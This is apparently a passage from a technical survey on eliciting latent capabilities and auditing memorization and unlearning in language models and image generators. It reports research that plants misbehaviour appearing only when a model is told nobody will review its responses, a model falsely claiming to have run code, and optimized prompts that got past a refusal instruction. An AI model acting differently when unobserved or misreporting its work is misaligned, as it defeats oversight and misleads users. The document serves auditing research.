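| Task | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token string | 19.1 | 1.81 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 13.3 | 6.42 | 2.37 | 1.16 | 0.005 |
| Predict a token eight steps ahead | 27.8 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 9.75 |
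| Predict ordinary text | 3.41 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.41 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| Find a path on a grid | 4.00 | 1.15 | 0.761 | 0.678 | 0.638 |

Nordby expected no gain on ordinary text, since training had already optimized the model to predict it. The result is a useful check that soft prompts don't lower every loss. He adds that a large gain on ordinary text, with no other explanation, could be a warning that a model predicts worse than it can.

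Some of the other gains look larger than they are because of their high starting losses. Guessing uniformly over the 50,304 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would give a loss of ln(50,304) ≈ 10.8, and a higher loss means the model is confident in the wrong tokens. The loss for predicting eight steps ahead starts far above 10.8 and ends slightly below it, so most of the drop comes from removing misplaced confidence.

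The repetition result has a more serious problem because each prompt was trained and tested on one fixed string, and only the text before the prompt changed. The loss of 0.0004 shows that four vectors can make the model print one particular token repeatedly after text it hasn't seen. It doesn't show that they switched on an ability to repeat things, because the prompt could encode the token itself, and the model can keep printing a single token without copying. With the nine-token string, copying can help from the second round on, but the prompt has to supply the first. Training one prompt to repeat whatever string comes before it, then testing it on new strings, would remove this ambiguity.

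A distance of one vector is weak evidence when the desired output is short and fixed, since a single input vector can make larger models reproduce hundreds of arbitrary tokens. Long distances are ambiguous too. In the same 70M model, Fort's attacks controlled about 24 random tokens by altering one vector, while Nordby's prompts needed somewhere between 16 and 64 vectors to produce nine. Nordby's prompts had to work after any text and Fort's after only one, which may account for part of the difference. Training difficulties probably account for some as well, since the distance partly reflects how well the optimizer worked. Nordby reports that training on repetition was unstable, and with 16 vectors his largest model did worse on a five-token string (1.40) than on the nine-token one (0.557).

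### Chess, pathfinding and the size of the prompt

Chess and pathfinding are better tests, because the correct output changes with every game or board and no prompt could store them all. On chess, the 70M model kept improving as the prompt grew to about 512 vectors, where its loss was 0.994. But even with the best prompts, the models struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that the models probably have no significant chess ability, and that the prompts repurposed parts of their existing machinery to imitate surface features such as the way moves are written.

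The vector count also understates how many weights he trained. In these two tasks, a separate small network computes each vector from conditions such as the players' ratings. For the 70M model, each network has about 66,000 weights, so the longest chess prompt, with 1,024 vectors, required training about 68 million weights, nearly as many as the frozen model contains. With that many trained weights, a falling loss could easily reflect skills learned during this training.

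In the pathfinding task, the model gets an 8-by-8 board and must give the moves from one square to another. One vector lowers the 70M model's loss from 4.00 to 1.15. Guessing uniformly among the four directions gives a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so most of that drop could come from learning the format. Reaching 0.638, or 0.544 in a 410M model, requires learning more than the format, but it is unclear how much of that is route finding, because the loss doesn't measure how many boards the model solved. Nordby couldn't locate the saturation point because he had to stop training early and 64 vectors did worse than 16 in the two larger models.

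As a shuffled control, researchers could train a second prompt on boards paired with paths from other boards. That prompt could learn the format and the most common moves but not how to find a route, so the gap between the two prompts' losses would measure how much using the board lowers the first prompt's loss. Repeating both searches on an untrained Pythia would show how much of that gap depends on the model's training.

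### Counting the bits that training adds

The number of vectors measures a prompt's capacity, while excess description length (EDL) measures how much of that capacity the prompt uses. Donoway and colleagues developed EDL to distinguish eliciting, which brings out a capability the model already has, from teaching, which adds one. In the formula given earlier, each example contributes the amount by which the model was worse at that point in training than at the end.

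The first term of that formula comes from prequential coding, a way of sending data using a model that is trained as the data is sent. Suppose Alice has a set of labeled examples and Bob has only the inputs. Both start with identical copies of a model. Alice encodes the first label using the model's predictions, which takes fewer bits the more probability the model gave that label. Bob decodes the label, both train their copies on it in the same way, and they move on to the next. At the end, Bob has all the labels and the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

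The total she sent includes bits that will never help with another example. To remove them, we subtract the number of bits it would take to send the same number of new labels using the finished model. This is why random labels give a value near zero.

A quiz of 100 questions with four options each gives a numerical example of two of their toy models. Every training example is a question drawn at random, with repeats. Two models start at chance, so each initially needs log2(4) = 2 bits to encode an answer. The first model already encodes all the answers, but not which of four lettering schemes the quiz uses. One example is enough to identify the scheme, and every later answer takes zero bits. The model's EDL is therefore 2 bits, whatever the number of examples.

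The second model has none of the answers and learns each one when it first meets the question. After k examples, the chance that a random question is still new to it is 0.99^k. The labels up to that point have cost 200 × (1 − 0.99^k) bits on average, and k further labels would cost 2k × 0.99^k, so

EDL = 200 × (1 − 0.99^k) − 2k × 0.99^k

| Examples | Eliciting: total bits | Per example | Teaching: total bits | Per example |
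|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 53.6 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.01 | 119.6 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 199.9 | 0.20 |

Both models go from chance to a perfect score, but the second absorbs a hundred times as much information. Donoway and colleagues propose that the per-example figure also distinguishes eliciting from teaching, because it falls from the start when training elicits but can rise before it falls when training teaches. In their own version of the teaching case, a model can't generalize until it has trained on every concept, which takes about 519 random draws for 100 concepts.

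### How one example can settle so much

In the quiz, a single 2-bit label improved the first model's answers to all 100 questions because it identified a rule that applied to all of them. An example can remove more than 2 bits of uncertainty. If a learner is considering 1,024 equally likely rules and only one predicts the label it then sees, that label removes log2(1,024) = 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule.

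Donoway and colleagues say that a label can provide more information than its own entropy, and that the mutual information between label and rule can be large even when the label's entropy is small. This can't be right as an average, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable. A yes-or-no label can remove 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule if the learner gave that answer a 1 in 1,024 chance, but encoding that answer also takes 10 bits. Averaged over the possible answers, a yes-or-no label removes at most one bit. When a single training example transforms a model, it is more likely that there were few rules to choose from or that the example was a long worked answer, which contains many labels.

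### Easy tasks look like latent skills

A low EDL shows that a model needed little information to improve. This may be because the model already had the capability or because the task is simple. Learning that the continent is usually Antarctica takes a few bits and brings a network with random weights to 72%. That would look like elicitation, even though the network had no capability to elicit.

EDL also depends on the choice of test examples. In the quiz, the second model's 200 bits count only because the test repeats questions from training. If the model had instead seen each of the 100 questions once in training and the test had contained only new ones, its EDL would have been zero, even though it had learned 100 facts.

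The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment that holds the task fixed and changes the model, which Donoway and colleagues summarize ahead of a separate empirical paper. Teaching a model a related skill first, such as multiplication written with operators, made training on a later task look like eliciting rather than teaching, and cut the information required roughly 10- to 100-fold. The task was the same both times, so its easiness can't explain the difference. They also found that EDL fell to nearly zero when they randomly permuted the labels.

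*Bits That Count* applies the same measure to several model families on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multistep reasoning. Eliciting took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from one example were enough to reach a large share of a model's best score.

A simpler version of this comparison is to run the same training on different base models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on 29 worked solutions from a stronger model. The model with 32 billion weights recovered substantial reasoning performance, while those with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. The 29 solutions therefore can't have contained the whole skill, although a larger model may also learn more from each example.

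Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, found a related pattern when they fine-tuned a model on biomedical terms. Latent knowledge predicted how quickly the model learned a fact and also predicted the model's limited success with facts withheld from training.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Training very few parameters also limits what training can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, an earlier paper by Donoway and others, measures how much of the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version can be closed by training only some parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%.

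In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion weights to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 numbers. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) explains that their method, TinyLoRA, builds the change to each part of the model from fixed random matrices. The trained numbers set how much of each matrix to use, and every part of the model can share the same numbers.

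Thirteen 16-bit numbers can't store the answers to all the training examples. They hold 208 bits, enough for about 30 answers if each were a whole number below 128. The arithmetic therefore has to come from the frozen model. When a search handles one question at a time, by contrast, capacity hardly ever rules out a stored answer.

It is less clear what the 208 bits contributed. They could easily encode a preference for longer working or for a particular answer format, and answer format also made a large difference to LatentSeek's gains on this benchmark. Such a gain still counts as eliciting, but it would mean the model could already solve the problems with a better prompt.

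The number of parameters needed to teach a model a skill also depends on the training method and the task. Morris and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written solutions, needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does to reach the same performance. This is probably because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce many details of a solution's wording, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) found that an image classifier needed more trained dimensions for a task with 100 classes than for one with 10, although the network was almost the same size.

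A small percentage of a model's parameters can also be a large number. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) recovered 73% to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning with about 0.03% as many trained parameters. For a model with 32 billion weights, 0.03% is nearly ten million parameters, which is enough that training could teach the model something new.

### Training a fraction of an adapter

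The same idea can help auditors look for behavior that a model shows only in unusual contexts. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on blatant examples of a behavior while allowing only a random fraction of the trainable parameters to change. In most experiments, the trainable parameters belonged to a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that modify a frozen model's weights. Models learned nothing when the fraction was too small, and every model learned every behavior when all the trainable parameters could change. At fractions in between, models that already had the behavior learned it faster than models that didn't.

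They could check this because they had planted some of the behaviors themselves. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B, each to misbehave in one way, such as ignoring clear dangers to the user, but only when the instructions said that nobody would review the responses. Five control models always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack brought out the behavior equally often in both groups. Training 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, none of which mentioned the lack of review, distinguished the misbehaving model from its control in all five pairs.

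They also tested behaviors that nobody had planted. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter trained, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviors. This comparison is less controlled than the one with planted behaviors, because the three behaviors may differ in difficulty and developers train models specifically to avoid the last two.

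Unlike the capability experiments, this method looks for tendencies. All of these models can write an angry reply or omit a warning, and the training reveals a tendency to do so. The auditor also has to guess the behavior in advance and supply examples, though examples on related topics were enough for seven models that other researchers had built with hidden behaviors. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a behavior. One way to measure the misses is to try the method on models with a known hidden ability, like the password-protected ones in *The Elicitation Game*.

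## Recovering memorized and unlearned text

Auditors may also want to know whether a model still holds a particular text or fact. A publisher might suspect that a model has memorized a novel, or a developer might want to confirm that a model no longer has certain hazardous knowledge. The most reliable way to remove such material is to train a new model from scratch without it, but this is so expensive that developers usually rely on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the material from the existing model.

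Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text, raising the model's loss on it. Gradient difference does the same but also trains normally on text the model should keep. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's activations for unwanted text toward a random direction while holding its activations for other text in place.

After unlearning, a model may fail to produce the text because the information is gone or because it has only become harder to reach. One way to find out is to search for a prompt that brings the text back, but the prompt may itself supply the text.

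### A prompt shorter than its output

One common definition counts a training text as extractable if some prompt makes the model output it. The definition doesn't limit the prompt, which could contain the text and ask the model to repeat it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave such prompts to the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The model copied verbatim 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages written after its training ended.

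Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, limit the prompt's length instead. They define the adversarial compression ratio of a text y for a model M as

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the text and x* is the shortest prompt of real tokens that makes the model generate exactly y by greedy decoding. They call a training text memorized if its ratio is above 1. For example, "To be or not to be, that is the question." takes 12 tokens. They found a four-token prompt for it, "urgesTOBE quote!", which gives a ratio of 12/4 = 3.

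There are too many possible prompts to test them all, so a search approximates x*, the shortest prompt that produces the text. The search starts with five random tokens and improves them with GCG, which uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tests a random batch of them and keeps the best. If the resulting prompt produces the text, the search tries again with one fewer token. Otherwise, it tries again with five more. The search may miss the shortest prompt, so the measured ratio can be too low but not too high. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a text.

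The length limit works because a prompt token can't carry more information than an output token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible texts of L tokens but only about V^(L−1) shorter prompts, and each prompt has one greedy continuation. At most about one in V of those texts (one in 50,000 for the Pythia models) can therefore have a ratio above 1, whatever the model has learned. This limit doesn't apply to soft prompts, because a single free vector in Pythia-1.4B can hold as many bits as 2,000 real tokens.

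Schwarzschild and colleagues searched for the shortest prompts that would make Pythia-1.4B output each of 100 famous quotations. The ratio of quotation length to prompt length averaged 1.17, and 47% of the quotations had a ratio above 1. When ChatGPT paraphrased the same quotations, the average fell to 0.68 and the share above 1 fell to 11%. The search never found a prompt shorter than the target for strings of random tokens, or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the model's training. Results for Wikipedia sentences from the training data fell between those for the quotations and the news.

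The random strings are a weak test because the definition practically guaranteed the result. By the count above, the chance that any of the 100 strings could have a shorter prompt was at most 0.2%. The news sentences are a more informative control, because English is predictable enough that the counting argument doesn't rule out compressing them.

### Compression without memorization

In principle, a short prompt could make a model produce an English sentence it has never seen. A 20-token sentence that needs 5 bits per token takes 100 bits, which seven prompt tokens could supply, for a ratio of nearly 3. Real models don't use prompts that efficiently. In Fort's measurements on Pythia-70M, one prompt token controls only about 1.9 bits of output. At that rate, a text can have a ratio above 1 only if the model needs fewer than 1.9 bits per token to produce it, because the model memorized the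 text or because the text is easy to predict.

The amount of unmemorized text that a prompt of a given length can elicit probably varies between models, which complicates comparisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues found higher ratios of output length to prompt length in larger Pythia models and concluded that larger models memorize more. But the ratios may also be higher because larger models predict unfamiliar quotations better or respond more precisely to prompts. Running the search in each model on quotations too recent to be in its training data would show how much these other factors contribute.

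Some long texts can be specified in very few bits. For example, a chat model can count from 1 to 1,000 when given a prompt of a few words. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge this case but consider it outside their scope, since they are mainly concerned with creative works. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) makes the same objection, using a prompt to repeat "cat" 1,000 times. One possible remedy is to count a text as memorized only if the prompt compresses it more than an ordinary compression program does. Far fewer texts counted as memorized when the standard was SMAZ, a compression program for short strings. But SMAZ only recognizes common fragments of English, so it wouldn't exclude counting.

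Cooper and colleagues looked for a counterexample in ordinary prose. They found a 22-token prompt that makes Llama 2 13B output a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, a ratio of output length to prompt length of 1.05. Brunson made the remark in 2026, long after the model was trained. The same procedure gave a ratio of 1.21 for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's well-known line, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take."

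The Brunson prompt contains much of its target, including the words "allowed", "think" and "scenario". The Hamlet prompt has the same flaw because it contains "TOBE". Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each target token it reuses. If each reused token counted as one extra prompt token, two would lower the Brunson ratio below 1, to 23/24. The Gretzky prompt reuses none of its target's words.

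The counterexample also relies on a looser rule for success. Cooper and colleagues accepted a prompt if the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities was at least 0.9, instead of requiring the exact greedy output. For 23 tokens, this guarantees only a 0.9^23 ≈ 9% chance of sampling the whole remark. They changed the rule because the code that accompanied the original method checks prompts with teacher forcing, and in 11 of their 16 runs it accepted a prompt that failed to reproduce the text in free generation. Small numerical differences caused these failures, as they did for some vectors fitted to long texts. Cooper and colleagues don't know whether the problem affected the published ratios.

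### Comparing a text with ones the model never saw

The more general solution that Cooper and colleagues propose is a matched comparison. The auditor chooses N control texts that resemble the suspected one in source, format and length but appeared after the model's training. After scoring all of them in the same way, the auditor computes

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the text) / (N + 1)

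A small p means that a text from outside the training data would rarely score so high. In a compression audit, the score would be the ratio. If none of 100 controls had a ratio as high as the suspected text's, p would be 1/101, or about 1%. The Associated Press sentences are an imperfect control for famous quotations because they differ in style. Recent quotations, like Brunson's, would be a closer match.

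Their own experiment shows how much controls can matter. They gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later articles. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. They criticize several studies for relying on short matches without such a comparison, including *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reports that fine-tuning makes GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models recite copyrighted books.

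An auditor may not need to search for a prompt when the text is long. The model assigns a probability to each token given the real text before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of a passage. Cooper and colleagues did this for every stretch of 50 tokens in *The Da Vinci Code*, using Llama 3.1 70B. As a control, they used a later novel by the same author, after removing its quotations from older sources. Passages more probable than any in the later novel covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Many of these were still extremely improbable, and only 12.3% of the book consisted of passages that the model would be nearly certain to produce verbatim within 100,000 tries. A model can therefore hold a detailed trace of a text without being likely to output that text to any user.

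### Texts a model won't recite

The compression ratio was also meant to detect models that only appear to have forgotten a text. Schwarzschild and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotations. The model then refused to give one, but adding a few optimized tokens to the request still made it recite a quotation word for word. The system prompt hadn't changed the model's weights, so the model hadn't lost any memorized text. The ratios in this experiment overstate the compression, though, because they count only the optimized tokens and not the rest of the request.

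The researchers then tested unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them through fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small open model, on all 4,000 answers and used gradient ascent to unlearn 5% of them. After 16 steps, the model couldn't reproduce any of the unlearned answers exactly, but many still had ratios above 1. The researchers concluded that the model still memorized these answers.

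One of their examples suggests another explanation. After 20 steps, the model kept the form of the answer but got the content wrong, saying that an author's parents were an environmental scientist and an architect instead of a real estate agent and a doctor. A sentence like this can be compressible because most of it follows a pattern that the model learned from the other authors, and the prompt supplies the two professions. Running the same search on a copy of Phi-1.5 fine-tuned on only the other 95% of the answers would test this.

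The evidence is stronger for a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that Eldan and Russinovich trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it still answered questions about the books correctly in Russian and tended to give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. With optimized prompts, they elicited 50% of a set of Harry Potter responses, compared with 57% from the original model. The Russian answers are convincing on their own, because they didn't come from a search that had access to the correct answers.

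### Soft prompts that contain the answer

Soft prompts are a much more powerful way to search, and whether they can provide evidence depends on what information the search is given. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) kept the answers out of the search. It optimized free vectors to make the Harry Potter model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase that did not reveal the answer. For TOFU, the phrase was always "Sure, the answer is". The model had to generate the rest of the reply itself.

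On 55 questions about Harry Potter, the original model scored 34.5% and the unlearned one 3.6%. The attack raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9% with a single vector shared by all questions, but only to 25.5% with a separate vector for each. Shared vectors fitted to a quarter of the questions reached 28.6% on the rest. Schwinn and colleagues think fitting a vector to one question makes it too specific to the opening phrase.

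However, the comparison with the original model is uneven, because a question counted as answered if any reply collected during the attack contained the correct answer, whereas the original model had one try. Drawing 100 replies per question from the unlearned model, without any attack, already gave 27.8%. Much of the recovery may therefore have come from the extra tries, and some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

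Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, examined the case where the search targets the full answer. They reasoned that if unlearning works, eliciting a text should take more soft tokens (the individual vectors of a soft prompt) after unlearning than before. They placed soft tokens after each question and optimized them for up to 3,000 steps. If the model didn't produce the answer, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16.

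They ran this test on Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8b-instruct, using TOFU and seven unlearning methods. Crucially, they also ran it on the original models, which had never seen the invented authors. These are the average numbers of soft tokens needed for some of the models:

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
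| Unlearned by gradient difference | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| Unlearned by training to refuse | 3.40 | 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. That alone wouldn't prove the models equal, because the numbers varied widely between questions, with standard deviations above 3. But the search also elicited the answers from models that couldn't have learned them, so eliciting them from an unlearned model is no evidence that it retains them. With 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough to produce each answer.

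Chen and colleagues found that the unlearned Llama 2 needed an average of 4.1 to 6.5 soft tokens on Harry Potter, depending on the prompt format. The model also output information that unlearning was meant to remove when they reworded their questions in its chat format. Unlearning had failed, as Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded, but a successful soft token attack couldn't have shown that.

Chen and colleagues then used random strings as targets, drawing each character from 94 letters, digits and symbols. One soft token could make the model produce 150 random characters, more than any text in TOFU contains, and ten could make it produce 400. They found a working prompt for all five strings they tried at each length, although some searches needed several restarts. These lengths are far from the limit. A string of 150 such characters takes about 983 bits to specify, and Kuratov and colleagues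 fitted much longer random texts into a single vector the size of one soft token.

The fitted vectors also didn't show where the answers came from. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish vectors fitted to the original models from those fitted to models trained on TOFU, but the classifier didn't generalize to vectors fitted to the unlearned models.

They direct their criticism at soft token attacks in general, including the one by Schwinn and colleagues, but it applies fully only to searches that are given the answer. Optimizing a vector to produce "Sure, the answer is" doesn't use a character's name or an author's profession, so a correct answer must come from the model, by memory or by luck. Audits of image generators that are supposed to have forgotten a concept raise the same question about what the search was given.

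### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Auditors with access to a model's weights can retrain it instead of searching for a prompt. If an unlearned model quickly regains the lost knowledge, that knowledge may never have been removed. But retraining on the same facts can also teach them again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some tests of unlearning put substantial new information into the model, and it recommends minimizing this.

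Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should look no different, on average, from those of a model that learned 1949 and then went through the same unlearning.

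Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate whether it is high. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, split the set at random into T and V, retrain the model on T and test it on V. Because the model unlearned T and V in the same way, retraining on T may undo a general suppression of such facts. But T doesn't contain the answers to V, so any that the model recovers have to come from its weights.

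This argument holds only if the facts in T don't help anyone guess the facts in V. Knowing that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help in guessing that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Many questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, overlap much more. Two of them, worded almost identically, are about the purpose of one program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one version were in T and the other in V, a model that had lost the fact would seem to recover it. Deeb and Roger filtered the biology and cybersecurity questions so strictly that only 785 of 3,260 remained.

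The experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining: the years of historical events, the filtered WMDP questions, and MMLU questions divided by subject. Each test used 628 four-option questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, so that the model would have to lose the facts and not just the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

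Besides gradient difference and RMU, they tried training the model on incorrect answers. For each method, they chose a strength that lowered performance on other material by no more than 5%. They measured success as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

Because the original model is also retrained, any general improvement at answering these questions affects both numbers. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets of pretrained facts. Making RMU much stronger did not help. Even when it had reduced performance on other material to about 25%, retraining on T recovered much of the accuracy on the years of historical events.

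The recovery rate slightly exaggerates how much knowledge returned, because blind guessing gets 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scores 80%, a model with no relevant knowledge would have a recovery rate of 31%. A model with a recovery rate of 88% would score 70.4%, and its lead over guessing would be 83% of the original model's.

### Invented facts and hidden ones

Deeb and Roger's fourth dataset pairs random names with random birth years, so the facts are independent by design. They fine-tuned the model on these birthdays before making it unlearn them. As a control, they took a model that had never seen the birthdays and retrained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, only slightly above chance, and choosing the best of many training settings could account for some of that gap. There is no equivalent control for the pretrained facts, because it would require a Llama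 3 that had never read about them.

After unlearning by gradient difference or incorrect answers, the recovery rate for birthdays was below 35%, close to chance. Only RMU still had a high recovery rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU that first teach a model invented facts can make unlearning look more effective than it would be on the facts developers want to remove. They tested only one such dataset, and the result was sensitive to its details. Retraining did recover the information in an earlier version, where a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays.

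A low recovery rate could also mean that the facts were still in the model but retraining on T failed to recover them. To test whether retraining could recover facts known to be present, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, although the first half still encoded them. Retraining on T brought accuracy back up to 83%.

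The method could still miss facts hidden separately, each in a different part of the network, because recovering one would not help recover the rest. It also doesn't suit cases where the goal is to remove a general skill, such as programming, because the skill can't be divided into parts that carry no information about each other.

### Relearning, repair and test-taking tricks

Later work provides some of the missing controls. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch so that they could compare unlearned models with ones that had never learned the material. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two produced almost identical outputs, even on Korean text.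 When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random initial weights to imitate the English-only model. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Since all three models behaved almost identically before retraining, the difference in how fast they learned Korean must have come from something that Korean training had left in the weights. Therefore, no test of ordinary outputs can establish that knowledge is gone. To make unlearning last, they propose training a fresh or partly randomized network to imitate an unlearned model.

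*Erase or Hide?* (2025) uses retraining data with even less information about the unlearned facts. After several unlearning methods had reduced Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on a set of facts to 0%, the researchers retrained the resulting models on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. Most of the models recovered some of the lost knowledge. General instructions can't have taught them those facts, so the recovery is good evidence that the unlearning methods had not removed the recovered facts.

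Retraining can also raise a model's score on removed material for reasons unrelated to the removed facts. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr-7B model that gradient ascent had damaged so badly that it scored only 26.3% on general questions. Retraining raised its score on the removed material by 16.5 points, but it also raised its general score to 54.5%, so it had partly repaired a broken model instead of bringing back specific knowledge. Testing general knowledge before and after retraining is a simple way to detect this. The same evaluation found that the methods that looked best before retraining tended to allow the most recovery afterward. On Zephyr, RMU had brought accuracy on the removed material close to chance, and retraining raised it by 27.8 points.

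Test questions about independent facts can still share a shortcut, such as the correct answer often being the longest option. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) introduces a method that targets only the parts of a model's activations specific to the unwanted facts, and reports that it withstands retraining over 30 times better than earlier methods on WMDP. On the cybersecurity questions that retraining did recover, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions. The retrained model may have learned to choose long answers, much as the prompts trained by Zhong and colleagues learned to favor common ones. Feng and colleagues also warn that many evaluations of unlearning depend on spurious correlations. Giving the same questions to a model that never had the knowledge would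 show how well it can score using such a shortcut.

Retraining results are also easy to misread when methods start from different scores. Suppose retraining raises one unlearned model's accuracy from 28% to 50% and another's from 45% to 55%. The second model gains less but ends up with more of the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which uses Deeb and Roger's test, therefore measures recovered knowledge by accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining. To compare unlearning methods fairly, it also pairs model versions with nearly the same accuracy before retraining.

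### What an auditor can conclude

A compression search suits questions about exact wording, such as whether a model memorized a poem. If the passage's compression ratio is well above those of similar texts written after the model was trained, and the prompt doesn't reuse the passage's words, the model probably memorized it. A high ratio for a sentence that states a fact says less about whether the model retains the fact, because it may have kept the rest of the sentence but lost the one word that matters. An auditor who cares about the fact should test that word separately.

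An auditor who fits a soft prompt to the full answer learns only that someone who has access to the weights and already has the text can make the model print it, not whether the model remembers it. If the auditor instead optimizes only for a neutral opening, correct answers can be evidence of memory, provided that a model without the knowledge gives fewer of them in the same number of tries.

Retraining on some facts and testing on others is the best of these tests of whether unlearning left a body of facts in the weights. It provides little evidence about any single fact, since the model can guess the answer to a four-option question correctly by chance. It also requires permission to retrain the model and enough independent facts for both retraining and testing.

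None of these tests can prove that information is gone. A compression search may miss the shortest prompt, a neutral opening may not bring out information the model still stores, and retraining may fail to recover facts that remain. Chen and colleagues suggest that auditing a finished model may never be enough, and that auditors may instead have to verify the developer's procedure for removing the data.

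## Recovering erased concepts from image generators

Developers of image generators also try to make their models forget things, usually an artist's style or a kind of object. Attempts to recover these concepts raise the same question as soft token attacks on language models: whether a search that starts from the answer, in this case a whole image, reveals anything about the model.

Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open diffusion model that generates images from written prompts. Its developers mixed random noise into training images and trained a network, the denoiser, to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, called the seed, which is 16,384 numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The denoiser removes the noise gradually, often over 50 steps, guided by a prompt such as "a church". The result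 is a compressed image, also of 16,384 numbers, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. If the process adds no further randomness, the same seed and prompt always give the same image.

Concept erasure changes the model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept on request but still draws everything else. Some methods retrain the denoiser, some edit only the weights through which the prompt influences the denoiser, and some retrain the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors. Developers usually test erasure by prompting the model with the concept's name, such as "church". This test can't show whether the model has lost the ability to draw churches or has only stopped responding to the word.

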